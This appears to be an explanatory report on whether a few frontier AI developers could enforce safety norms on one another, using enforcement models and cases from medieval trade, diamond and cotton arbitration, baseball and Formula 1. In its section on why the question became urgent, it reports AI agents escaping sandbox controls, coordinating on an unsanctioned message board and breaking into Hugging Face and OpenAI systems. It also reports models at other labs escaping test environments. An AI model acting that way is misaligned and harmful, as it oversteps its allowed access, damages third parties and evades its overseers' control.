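# Private enforcement of safety norms among a few large AI developers

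## What is private enforcement, and why is it proposed for AI developers?

Private enforcement means that parties other than the state find and penalise breaches of a rule. Examples include a guild expelling a member for selling underweight goods and neighbours refusing to lend tools to someone who never returns them. In 2026, several of the handful of companies that build the most capable AI systems proposed to set safety rules for one another and enforce them without waiting for a law.

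A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety norm is a shared rule about how frontier developers train, test, secure or release their models, whether or not a law requires it.

### Four jobs, and who does them

Enforcing a rule involves four jobs: writing the rule, detecting possible breaches, judging whether the conduct was a breach, and imposing the penalty. A modern state gives these jobs to separate offices: a parliament, inspectors and police, courts, and bailiffs or prisons. Private arrangements divide them differently and sometimes leave a job unassigned. In late 2026, for example, six governments and ten AI companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada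 signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce those promises. The signatories had written a rule and made some provision for detecting breaches, but had not settled who would judge breaches or impose penalties.

Private dispute resolution mainly covers judging. The parties choose a judge or arbitrator, who decides whether one of them broke a rule and what that party owes. For example, a homeowner and a builder can agree in their contract to take any dispute over bad work to an arbitrator. The arbitrator does not look for defects, so the homeowner has to notice a leaking roof. If the builder ignores the decision, the homeowner needs a court to collect.

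Private enforcement means that private parties detect and penalise violations of a norm. For example, the pubs in a town may agree to share the names of customers who start fights, and every pub then refuses to serve them. The penalty works because all the pubs apply it, whereas a customer barred from only one could drink at another.

In league-style rule-setting, rivals who need one another set common limits on how they compete and give a central office power to punish breaches. For example, the clubs in an amateur football league vote on who may play, and the league secretary docks points from a club that fields an unregistered player. The clubs accept this because a club without opponents has no matches. AI developers are also rivals, but it is much less obvious that they need one another, since OpenAI could still sell its products if it had no competitors.

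Under polycentric governance, several partly independent authorities have their own powers and can check one another. For example, a city health inspector can close a franchised restaurant's kitchen, the chain can withdraw the franchise, and the insurer can refuse cover. The inspector still comes if the chain's auditor is lazy, and the owner can appeal to a court if the inspector is unfair.

| Example | Writes the rule | Detects a breach | Judges it | Imposes the penalty |
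|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner and builder (private dispute resolution) | Both parties, in the contract | The party who suffers | An arbitrator both accepted | The loser pays, or a court makes it pay |
| Town pubs (private enforcement) | The pubs jointly | Any landlord | The landlords, informally | Every pub, by refusing service |
| Amateur football (league-style rule-setting) | The clubs, by vote | Opposing clubs and the league office | The league office | The league office, in points or fines |
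| Franchised restaurant (polycentric governance) | City, chain and insurer, each for itself | Each centre's own inspectors | Each centre, with courts on appeal | Each centre, with its own sanction |

These arrangements overlap. A league is one way of organising private enforcement, and it may send appeals to an outside arbitrator. A league can also be one of the centres in a polycentric system.

### Who the frontier developers are

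*AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly survey by the London law firm Fladgate, refers to four leading laboratories: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Meta, which owns Facebook, is usually counted as the fifth. All five and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI controls with the Trump administration, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

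It is not clear exactly which developers belong to the group. Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada also train general-purpose models, and both signed the Paris call, which Google and Meta did not. Chinese laboratories are a harder case, because American developers judge how cautious they can be by comparison with them. The Indian Express reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks US companies should not slow down unilaterally while Chinese ones remain free to advance.

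Any private scheme would therefore have about five core members. Companies in a group this small can monitor one another more easily than those in a larger group, but each departure does more damage to the scheme.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, programs that plan and act on a computer with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Drawing on OpenAI's report and an outside investigation, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents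 were on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found evidence only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

The damage was small, but the incident matters for enforcement because OpenAI, which had the best view of the agents, had not detected the breach when the victim disclosed it. A rule against letting models attack outsiders would therefore have done little good that week. Fladgate notes that by the end of September, Google, Anthropic and Meta had also confirmed that models had escaped their test environments.

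In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down and gave two reasons. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which he said had sped up progress sharply since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, and he gave no calculation to support it.

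Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to its systems and staff. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to admitting evaluators. The second step requires rivals to act together, and Amodei conceded that parts of it are "legally challenging" and would require government support.

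Governments ordinarily set safety rules for dangerous products, but Amodei argues that companies should act in the meantime because passing laws is slow and AI is moving quickly. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that "AI companies can and should voluntarily work together to set standards". Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation in the United States had indeed largely stalled at the end of November. The new Congress due in January might change that.

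Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a joint standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies later planned to launch it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

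On Amodei's account, private enforcement is a stopgap rather than a replacement for law. It fills the gap until there is a backstop, meaning a court, regulator or law that acts if the private arrangement fails. His follow-up essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out principles for legislation, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports his view that only a legal requirement can secure compliance across the industry.

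### Rules of practice and limits on pace

The proposals mix two kinds of rule that burden a company in very different ways. A norm of practice governs how a developer does work it already planned to do, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or protecting the model's files from theft. A limit on pace governs when the developer may go ahead, for example by requiring it to wait a fixed time before training its next model. A pacing agreement is a joint commitment among developers to limit how fast they advance their models' capabilities.

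Some rules fall in between, such as the capability checkpoint described by Holland & Knight, a law firm that analysed Amodei's plan. For example, a developer whose model can exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate must obtain specified safety certifications before going further. The developer loses little time if it has the certifications ready, but otherwise it has to stop. The firm also lists more direct limits that developers might agree on, such as caps on the computing power used in training or on the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. These kinds of rules also differ under competition law, because a joint promise to slow down looks to a court much more like an agreement to restrict output than joint safety research does.

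A limit on pace usually sets a competitor back more than a testing rule does. Engineers can prepare a product launch while testers examine the model, so a testing rule may delay the launch by only a few days. A waiting rule delays it by the full waiting period. It also keeps the newest model from the researchers who would use it to build the next one, and if AI really is speeding up AI research, those delays compound.

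Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His company, Anthropic, plans to try a 14-day wait on its own, which is roughly a quarter to a sixth as long as the wait he wants for all developers. A first trial may be short for other reasons, but the gap is about what one would expect if waiting alone puts a developer at a disadvantage.

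Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a very large amount of data. UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continued and would recover some of the lost time, but not all of it. A pacing agreement would have to specify whether developers could continue such research during a delay.

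### When complying pays

A company that weighs only its own interest will keep a rule when breaking it costs more than it brings in. The enforcement condition puts this as an inequality. A developer complies if

g ≤ p·δ·L/(1−δ)

Here g is the one-time gain from cheating, p is the chance that the others detect it, and L is the loss the cheating company suffers in each later period if it is caught. δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the company gives the next period relative to the present one. g and L must be in the same units.

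The right-hand side is the present value of a cheating company's expected future losses. A company that cheats gains g today. If the others catch it, it loses L in every later period. It values the next period's loss at δL today, the loss after that at δ²L, and so on. The sum δL + δ²L + δ³L + … equals δL/(1−δ), which the company multiplies by p because detection is uncertain.

Suppose that skipping a safety test gains a developer 10, that rivals catch half of all such breaches, that a developer caught doing so loses 3 in every later period, and that δ is 0.9. These losses are worth 0.9 × 3 / 0.1, or 27, so the expected loss from cheating is half that, or 13.5. This exceeds the gain of 10, so the developer does better by complying. The chance of detection could drop to about 0.37, or the loss per period to about 2.2, before cheating became the better choice.

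If the rule instead limits the pace of development, and breaking it gains 20 with everything else unchanged, the condition fails. Rivals would have to catch about three breaches in four to restore it. They would probably catch fewer than before, because a company can start a training run in secret, whereas a release is public. That secrecy is the main reason Amodei puts embedded evaluators ahead of any agreement on pace. The numbers here are only illustrative, but a rule that is more tempting to break and easier to break in secret needs much stronger enforcement.

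Each of the four jobs affects a term in the inequality. Writing the rule affects g, because a vague rule lets a company take most of the gain without technically cheating. Detection and, in effect, judging both determine p, since a company goes unpunished if rivals notice its breach but a weak tribunal excuses it. The penalty determines L, and because a private group cannot jail anyone, L has to come largely from withholding a club benefit, something valuable that only members in good standing receive.

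The formula assumes that a penalty begins in the next period, but late detection delays the penalty and weakens it. If the losses in the first example start three periods later, their expected value falls from 13.5 to about 9.8, which is less than the gain from cheating. The formula also treats δ as fixed, although δ drops when a company expects to leave the group or to win the race outright.

The executives disagree partly about how large g is. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued, in Fladgate's summary, that laboratories already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. If he is right, g is small and developers need little policing. Amodei also relies partly on market pressure. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Losing recruits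 is a kind of penalty, and it raises L without any central office. But he gives no figures for the effect, and he is describing an advantage of his own company. He also accepts that commercial pressure in the other direction is very real, and InfoCom reports his argument that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. On that view, the inequality has to hold for the developer with the most to gain from cheating, not just for the average one.

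## How have merchants enforced rules on one another?

Long-distance merchants have often had to rely on people they could not easily take to court. A buyer who pays in May for cloth due in July has little recourse if the seller goes home to another country and sends bad cloth, or none. Economists and lawyers have studied how these traders kept one another honest, and much of the theory of private enforcement comes from this research. The medieval cases are the best known, but historians dispute much of the evidence for them. The modern cases, in diamonds and cotton, are better documented.

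### A judge who cannot make anyone pay

In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from across western Europe met at the fairs of Champagne, in north-eastern France. Many brought only samples and sold goods they promised to deliver later. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked why anyone would keep such a promise when no court could seize the goods of a merchant who had already left.

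They treat each deal as a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if both are honest than if both cheat. Two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, both earn nothing.

Two people who trade with each other often can solve this problem alone, because each can punish the other's cheating the next time they trade. A large community can solve it too, even if the same two people rarely meet, as long as everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, because a cheat's next partner can then punish him. But Milgrom and his co-authors prove that if no two traders ever meet twice and nobody can observe other people's deals, everyone cheats every time. The judge supplies the missing information about how traders have behaved.

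In their model, each round of trade has six steps:

1. Each merchant may pay the judge a fee, Q, to learn whether the partner has an unpaid judgment on record.
2. The two merchants trade, each honestly or dishonestly.
3. A merchant who paid for a query may appeal to the judge, at a cost of C, and accuse the partner of cheating.
4. The judge establishes what happened and awards damages, J, to an honest merchant whose partner cheated.
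5. The loser chooses whether to pay, since nobody can force him.
6. The judge enters any unpaid judgment in a permanent record.

Each merchant queries the judge before trading, and two merchants trade honestly only if both have queried and both have clean records. A merchant who refuses to pay a judgment therefore never finds an honest partner again.

That is why the judge needs no force behind him. A loser who pays can go on earning 1 − Q in every later round, which is the profit from an honest trade less the query fee. A loser who refuses earns nothing from then on. He does better to pay as long as

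f(J) ≤ (1 − Q)·δ/(1 − δ)

where f(J) is what it costs him to pay damages of J, including anything he loses in turning land or stock into money, and δ is again the weight he gives the next round. This is the enforcement condition with detection certain and 1 − Q as the loss per period. The other merchants carry out the punishment, and it costs them nothing, because they expect a defaulter to cheat them anyway.

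The award must be small enough that the loser would rather pay it than leave, but it also has a minimum size. It has to cost the cheat at least α − 1, the extra profit from cheating, or he will cheat and pay the award. The victim has to receive at least C, or he will not complain and the judge will never hear of the breach.

In the hardest example that Milgrom and colleagues give, honest trade earns 1, cheating earns 7, a query costs one-third, a complaint costs 3, and half of what the cheat pays in a judgment is lost in the transfer. A judgment that costs the cheat 6 cancels his extra gain and gives the victim 3, which just covers the complaint. If the cheat refuses to pay, he loses two-thirds in every later round, which is the profit from honest trade minus the cost of the query. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, those future profits are worth 6 today, so he is just willing to pay. If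 δ were 0.85, they would be worth only about 3.8, and he would refuse.

Step 3 gives each merchant a selfish reason to check a partner's record, because only merchants who have queried can appeal. Without that rule, each would like to leave the checking to others, since it mostly benefits other people by deterring cheats who might have robbed them. The fees also pay the judge when nobody has cheated.

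A judge with this much influence might abuse it, for example by threatening to list an honest merchant as a defaulter unless he pays a bribe. Milgrom and his co-authors describe an equilibrium in which merchants refuse, because anyone who pays once expects the judge to demand more. The judge then loses the fee and gains nothing. They found it harder to deter a judge from taking bribes to hide a real defaulter's record, and did not solve that problem.

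### Did the fairs work like this?

Medieval merchants probably did not rely on private enforcement, according to the historians who have looked most closely. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, conclude that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. A column reposted as Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015) says that the fairs had no private judges and that a dedicated public court sat throughout each one. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, goes further and treats the idea of a medieval merchants' law as a myth. She argues that medieval commerce had little room for a specialised law and that merchants had little need of one.

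The 1990 paper anticipates part of this criticism. It allows that the judge "might be a local official or a private merchant", and calls the model a stylisation that belongs to no particular place or date. Who employs the judge makes no difference to the argument, but it matters whether the judge could use force. This is awkward for the paper, which reports that the fairs controlled who came in and would jail a merchant caught cheating. The fairs could not jail a merchant who had already gone home, so reputation may still have mattered for later deliveries. But the fairs are weak evidence that merchants can do without public authority. The model is useful for its conditions, which anyone can check against another group.

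### Refusing to hire a cheat

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents overseas, who sold them and returned the proceeds. An agent could easily keep part of the money and blame a poor market. *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Greif, 1989) uses the geniza, a store of letters and documents from a Cairo synagogue, to argue that the traders dealt with this risk through a coalition. If an agent cheated one member, all the members refused to hire him.

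*Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) uses wages to explain why a merchant who had lost nothing would join a boycott of a cheating agent, even one who was a good salesman. To keep an agent honest, a merchant has to pay him enough that he would hate to lose the work. An agent with a clean record who stole once would also lose his prospects with every other member of the group. A known cheat has already lost those prospects, and honest service to one merchant does little to restore them, so he would need a higher wage to stay honest. Each merchant therefore saves money by hiring someone else, and nobody has to organise the boycott or punish those who break it.

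The letters show how widely word of a trader's unpaid debts could spread. Faille, reviewing Greif's later book on the subject, describes one from Sumhun ben Da'ud, a Tunisian trader staying in Sicily, to a business associate in Egypt. The associate had not paid two of Sumhun's creditors there, as Sumhun had asked. The creditors were now writing to people all over the Mediterranean, and Sumhun complained that "my reputation is being ruined".

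Edwards and Ogilvie dispute this case as well. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, they argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They accept that some of the traders had a network of trusted associates but say it had no clear membership and did not exclude outsiders. They also find that the Maghribis used the formal legal system to enforce agreements with agents, much as European merchants did.

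Greif rejected these claims. In the long version of *The Maghribi traders*, he disputes the historical claims one by one and says he had always noted that the Maghribis used courts for various purposes. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, maintains that a reputation shared across the whole group was particularly important among the Maghribis, whereas the Genoese relied more on courts and on one trader's standing with another. Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants*, accepts that the Maghribis enforced cooperation privately but changes the punishments in Greif's model to match what they actually did. He thinks this change matters most when traders cannot be sure who cheated.

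Sumhun's letter fits both accounts, since gossip can ruin a merchant whether or not the traders around him form a closed coalition. The two sides disagree about whether gossip alone was enough, but they agree that the Maghribis also had courts.

### Boycotting a ruler

A boycott is much harder to sustain when the target has something nobody else can offer. Foreign merchants in a medieval trading town depended for their safety on its ruler, who could also seize their goods. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argue in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that merchant guilds emerged in the late medieval period to make a ruler's promise of security believable.

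A ruler may profit from seizing a foreign merchant's cargo unless other merchants also stay away afterwards. Suppose a ruler collects 1 a year in tolls from each of 100 foreign merchants, he could seize one merchant's cargo worth 20, and δ is 0.9. If only the victim stays away, the ruler loses future tolls worth 9, so he gains by seizing the cargo. If all 100 stay away, he loses future tolls worth 900, so he will leave the cargo alone.

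Once the boycott starts, however, the town runs short of goods and prices rise. Each merchant is then tempted to return while the rest stay away, because he can sell at a large profit and the ruler has good reason to treat him well when so few others are coming. Unlike the Maghribi merchants, who saved money by joining a boycott, these merchants give up money by joining. According to the 1994 account, the guild therefore had to be able to punish members who traded with the boycotted town.

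Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, disagree about that last step. They rework the guilds' strategies in light of the historical evidence and find that a guild had to be able to restrict its membership but did not need to police its members. A guild that survives by limiting its membership looks rather like the guilds in an older theory, which describes them as monopolies that kept trade for themselves. Restricting membership can protect members from competitors as well as from a predatory ruler.

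### Diamonds: pay quietly or lose your name

*Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes the Diamond Dealers Club in New York, which then had 2,000 members and usually a waiting list. Members handled about 80 per cent of the rough diamonds entering the United States. Dealers often sold on credit and sealed the bargain with a handshake and a Yiddish phrase.

Members of the club sign an agreement to take diamond disputes with one another to its arbitrators. The club can fine or expel a member who sues instead. Members brought about 150 disputes a year. Bernstein estimates that 85 per cent of them settled in a compulsory conciliation stage, but she also reports that 30 to 40 cases a year went to judgment, which would put the settlement rate nearer 75 or 80 per cent. The arbitrators are fellow dealers, who must decide within ten days of the hearing and give no written reasons.

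Arbitrators can also impose penalties that go well beyond compensation. In one case, a dealer accused another of stealing a stone and then remembered where he had put it. The arbitrators ordered the accuser to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

As long as the loser pays promptly, the club officially keeps the dispute secret. If he has not paid within ten working days, it posts his picture in the clubroom and notifies the other bourses (diamond trading clubs) in a world federation of twenty. Each member bourse has agreed to enforce the others' judgments. A dealer who made an honest mistake can thus keep his good name by paying, but he loses it in every major market at once if he refuses. This is close to the Champagne model, in which the record lists only a merchant's unpaid judgments.

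The arbitrators suspend members more often than they expel them. Bernstein explains that an expelled dealer may feel he has nothing left to lose and challenge the club in court, while a suspended dealer still wants to come back.

### Cotton: clear rules and quick decisions

Cotton merchants built a similar system with more paperwork. According to *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein, 2001), the 90 member firms of the Memphis Cotton Exchange typically handled about 75 per cent of the American cotton trade and 35 per cent of the world's. Yet the exchange's arbitrators issued only about 92 decisions between 1944 and 1991, roughly two a year. All but four were unanimous. Cases decided from 1978 to 1991 took an average of 39 days from filing to decision, and the slowest took 84.

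The rules avoid words such as "reasonable" and set exact deadlines and penalties. Arbitrators apply them even when they dislike the result, and in one case they imposed a penalty while writing that it was unjust. One retired arbitrator told Bernstein that he and his colleagues looked first to the contract and then to the trade rules, because custom and background were too variable to rely on. This strictness produces some unfair results, but merchants can predict what will count as a breach, and arbitrators do not need to investigate anyone's motives.

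A merchant who ignores an arbitration award risks expulsion from his trade association, which publicises expulsions widely. Bernstein found that membership of a shippers' association strongly affected a merchant's profits at home and was essential for trading abroad. Bernstein also reports that merchants might respond to smaller offences by refusing to deal with the offender for a while or spreading a little gossip, and then go back to trading with him as normal.

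Fines and damages do not deter a firm that is already broke, but in both trades the prospect of returning after bankruptcy can still discipline it. A bankrupt member who wants to return must in practice repay everyone in the industry in full, even if a public bankruptcy court has cancelled part of the debt.

Disputes between merchants and textile mills went to a separate board, to which each side's trade association appointed one arbitrator. The mills' association did not expel members that ignored awards. Bernstein suggests that expulsion would have had little effect, because a mill could make money without being a member. But merchants and banks soon heard about a defaulting mill, partly because there were far fewer mills than merchants. The mill then had trouble buying cotton from merchants, or had to pay a high price or cash in advance.

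### How the diamond system weakened

In *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, Richman (2017) reports that diamond merchants have come to trust one another less in recent years and have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

Richman's explanation of why the system had worked also suggests where it was vulnerable. Diamonds are valuable and easy to hide, so selling them on credit is especially risky. Richman argues that arbitration helped by spreading information about merchants' past dealings, but that the trade also depended on families who passed their standing down the generations and on the institutions of the Orthodox Jewish community. A young dealer who stole would have damaged his family's name as well as his own, and outsiders could not easily offer the same guarantee. Credit Slips' *Commerce Without Law* (2017), a review of Richman's book on the trade, notes his warning that such close-knit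 systems can fall under the control of insiders and become opaque, hostile to outsiders and unwilling to innovate.

Bernstein had seen some of the strain 25 years earlier. Standard grading certificates and published price lists had let people with little expertise in gems become dealers, and competition had cut manufacturers' profits. New bourses were opening in Asia, and fewer dealers knew one another socially. The president of the world federation worried that dealers were thinking more about their "rights" and that the industry's independence from the courts would slowly disintegrate. Lower profits weaken enforcement because a dealer who earns less from the trade loses less when the others expel him.

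The diamond trade also had help from a monopolist. In 1992 the De Beers cartel controlled 80 to 85 per cent of the world's rough diamonds. It sold them to 150 to 200 chosen dealers and stopped inviting dealers to its sales if they declined the box of stones it offered. Its selling organisation backed the drive to create new bourses, and newcomers understood that their supply of stones depended on setting up arbitration and following the rules. Some of the discipline that looked like merchants policing one another may therefore have come from their dependence on De Beers.

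### How much work the courts did

None of these systems was clearly independent of the state. New York courts treat the diamond club's arbitration agreement as binding and will not hear a dispute that it covers. A dealer who wins an arbitration can ask a court to confirm the award, giving it the force of a court judgment. Cotton merchants and mills can do the same. Judges do not reconsider the merits, but they have set aside a diamond award because of private contact with an arbitrator. In another case, a court sent the dispute to an independent arbitrator because the club might appear biased after a letter circulated there accusing a party of sympathy for the Palestine Liberation Organization.

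Merchants who won in arbitration rarely needed a court's help in either industry. Bernstein takes this as evidence that concern for reputation was the main reason diamond dealers kept their agreements, and she adds that dealers outside the club seldom sued each other either. Dealers also told her that they offered members and non-members the same terms, which would be odd if they relied on the club's arbitrators.

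Her conclusion is plausible, but the rarity of court cases is weaker evidence for it than it seems. A debtor who knows that a court would order him to pay has a good reason to pay before anyone sues. The club's rules strengthen this reason, because a member who forces the winner to go to court owes an extra 15 per cent of the award for legal costs. Since the threat of a court order and the threat of disgrace both lead to prompt payment, the payment records cannot show which threat was responsible.

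Courts are least useful against a dealer who disappears. Benham's *Stateless Commerce*, a review of Richman's book of the same name, quotes Richman as writing that courts "can do virtually nothing" to secure a promise to pay later for diamonds. Reputation and family ties had to keep dealers from running off with the stones. Courts could help when a dealer stayed in business but disputed the bill.

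### What made exclusion hurt

Merchants lost little by excluding someone they could easily replace. A Maghribi merchant could hire another agent, and a diamond dealer had 2,000 fellow members to choose from. A merchant boycotting a town could not find another ruler for the same market, which is why the guild does so much disciplining in the 1994 account. An excluded frontier developer would also be hard to replace.

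Because dealers traded often, exclusion hurt them quickly. About 700 to 800 dealers used the New York club each day, so a dealer whose picture was posted there lost business by the next day. In the Champagne model, long gaps between trades lower δ and make cheating and leaving more attractive. Even with frequent trade, the threat of exclusion could fail when a lot of money was at stake. The largest diamonds usually went to public auction, partly because stealing one could be worth more than a dealer's reputation. Bernstein writes that cotton merchants who lost an arbitration were unlikely to challenge it in court unless the sum was extraordinary or they were planning to leave the industry.

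Finally, exclusion worked only if the merchant could not make a comparable living elsewhere. The Memphis exchange and the shippers' associations came close to meeting this condition for cotton merchants, but the mills' association had no such power over its members. Milgrom and colleagues admit that their model does not fully account for trade outside a single centre. They note that smaller fairs had trouble competing with Champagne because a merchant could cheat at one of them and return to Champagne without losing his rights there.

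The diamond club's expulsion of Martin Rapaport in the early 1980s showed the limits of its power. The official reason was that he had insulted the trade in the press, but Bernstein says that members actually objected to the price list he published. He had broken no contract and left no debt unpaid, so his expulsion gave other dealers no reason to fear doing business with him. The club also sued him, and the publicity prompted a federal competition inquiry into the club, which the government later dropped. Rapaport challenged his expulsion in court, settled, and returned as a member. By 1992 he was one of the club's arbitrators, and his price list was well established in the international trade.

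## How do sports leagues hold rivals to common limits?

Expulsion hurts a football club more than a diamond dealer, who still owns his stones and may find buyers elsewhere. The clubs in a league compete for a championship that none of them could stage or sell alone, so an expelled club keeps its players and stadium but has nobody to play. In the enforcement condition, L, the loss in each later period, is therefore close to everything the club earns.

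Clubs also depend on one another's honesty. If fans learn that players fixed one match, they start to doubt the others, and every club suffers. Pollack's *Take My Arbitrator, Please* opens with a remark by A. Bartlett Giamatti, later baseball's commissioner, that without an assumption of fairness "the contest cannot in its essence exist". Unlike most businesses, clubs need their rivals to stay solvent and reasonably strong.

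### A commissioner who can block what no rule forbids

Baseball's club owners set up a powerful central office after eight Chicago White Sox players fixed the 1919 World Series. In November 1920 the owners elected a federal judge, Kenesaw Mountain Landis, as sole commissioner. A proposal made during the drafting of the charter would have limited his authority, but Landis refused the job on those terms, and the owners voted the limits down.

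*Charles O. Finley & Co., Inc. v. Kuhn* (1978), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, recounts this history because the judges had to decide how far the commissioner's powers went. In June 1976 Charles Finley, the main owner of the Oakland Athletics, agreed to sell his rights to three star players, two to the Boston Red Sox for $2 million and one to the New York Yankees for $1.5 million. The two players Boston wanted had not signed new contracts and could have left Oakland as free agents after the season. Bowie Kuhn, then commissioner, held a hearing on 17 June and blocked the sales the next day. Nobody had broken a rule, but Kuhn thought the sales would weaken Oakland and let rich clubs buy success.

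Finley sued and lost. The owners' charter allowed the commissioner to investigate any act "not in the best interests" of baseball and to take whatever preventive, remedial or punitive action he thought appropriate. The court held that this power covered conduct that broke no rule. Twenty-one of the 25 parties to the charter testified that they had understood it that way. The judges added that the owners knew how to limit the commissioner's power when they wanted to. After Landis died in 1944, the owners barred the commissioner from objecting to anything the rules allowed, and did not lift that bar until 1964. The judges thought a court should not decide whether Kuhn had made a good decision.

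The owners had also promised not to take the commissioner to court. The judges enforced the promise because informed parties had made it freely, but they held that a court can still step in if the league breaks the law or its own charter, or if it denies a member the basics of a fair hearing. One of the three judges, Thomas Fairchild, would have limited the promise further, letting a club overturn a decision by showing that the commissioner was biased or malicious.

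Baseball's owners gave a trusted judge a vague mandate, whereas the cotton arbitrators applied exact rules and did not look into motives. A vague mandate covers conduct that nobody thought to prohibit, which would be useful to AI developers if new hazards appear faster than a committee can write rules. But the members have to trust whoever holds the office, and the changes of 1944 suggest that the owners trusted Landis himself more than the office. The charter capped fines at $5,000 for a club, so the commissioner's power came mainly from blocking deals and suspending people.

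Finley also claimed that Kuhn had broken competition law. That claim failed because the Supreme Court exempts baseball from federal competition law, an exemption no AI company could use. The Court has refused to extend it to American football, and in American Needle v. NFL (2010) it treated football clubs as separate businesses when they licensed their logos together.

### Formula 1's limits on research

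Formula 1 is the closest sporting parallel to frontier AI because its teams, about ten rich engineering organisations, limit their own research. Each team designs its own car, and a team that spends more on design can usually expect a faster one. In Autosport, a backer of the present limits said an earlier attempt at restraint, a "gentlemen's agreement", had failed because there were "not many gentlemen in the paddock".

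Formula One's governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), has capped what each team may spend since the 2021 season. According to the FIA's *Cost Cap Administration*, the teams, the FIA and the championship's commercial promoter approved the cap unanimously. They wanted to keep the sport affordable and the racing close.

The FIA's current *Section D* (2026) caps each team's spending at $215 million for a 2026 season of up to 24 races, plus $1.8 million for each extra race. The cap covers developing, building, testing and racing the cars, and teams can divide the money as they like. It excludes pay for drivers and the team's three other highest earners, as well as spending on marketing, property and legal work.

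A team could evade a spending limit by having another company do the spending. The rules therefore require a team to count the cost of any work on the car done by other companies in its corporate group. A limit on the computing power used to train AI models would need a similar clause, because a laboratory inside a large company could otherwise attribute a training run to another division.

The rules also make individuals answerable by requiring the team principal, chief executive, finance chief and technical director to each sign a declaration that the accounts are complete and accurate. Someone also signs for the team's ultimate owner. The team must keep its books and emails for the previous five reporting periods. It is liable for breaches by its staff and agents whether or not it knew about them.

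The Cost Cap Administration, a unit of the FIA, audits the accounts and investigates suspected breaches, including those that another team reports. It can settle with a team that accepts a breach. Otherwise, according to RacingNews365, a panel of six to twelve judges decides the case, and the team can appeal to the sport's International Court of Appeal. An overspend of less than 5 per cent counts as minor and a larger one as material. The panel can deduct championship points for either. According to RaceFans, it can also exclude a team from the championship for a material breach.

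The sport also limits how much each team may use its wind tunnel and its computer simulations of airflow, with tighter limits for more successful teams. The champions receive 70 per cent of a standard allowance, the runners-up 75 per cent and the third-placed team 80 per cent, according to *Red Bull handed $7m fine, aero testing reduction for cost cap breach*. This slows the leader and makes it harder for one team to stay ahead permanently. That helps enforcement, because a team that expected to stay ahead whatever happened would have little reason to fear what the others might do to it next year.

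### Red Bull's overspend

The first audit under the cap covered 2021, when Red Bull's Max Verstappen beat Lewis Hamilton to the drivers' title in a contentious finish. The FIA announced the audit results in October 2022, more than nine months after the accounting year ended. Red Bull was the only one of the ten teams to exceed the cap, then $145 million. Aston Martin stayed under the cap but broke the reporting rules.

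Sports Illustrated (2022) reported that the auditors had adjusted 13 areas of Red Bull's accounts, including sick pay, catering and the value of unused parts. Jackson, in The Independent, put the overspend at £1.864 million, about 1.6 per cent of the cap. If Red Bull had applied a tax credit correctly, the overspend would have been £432,652, or 0.37 per cent. The FIA said it had no evidence that the team had acted in bad faith.

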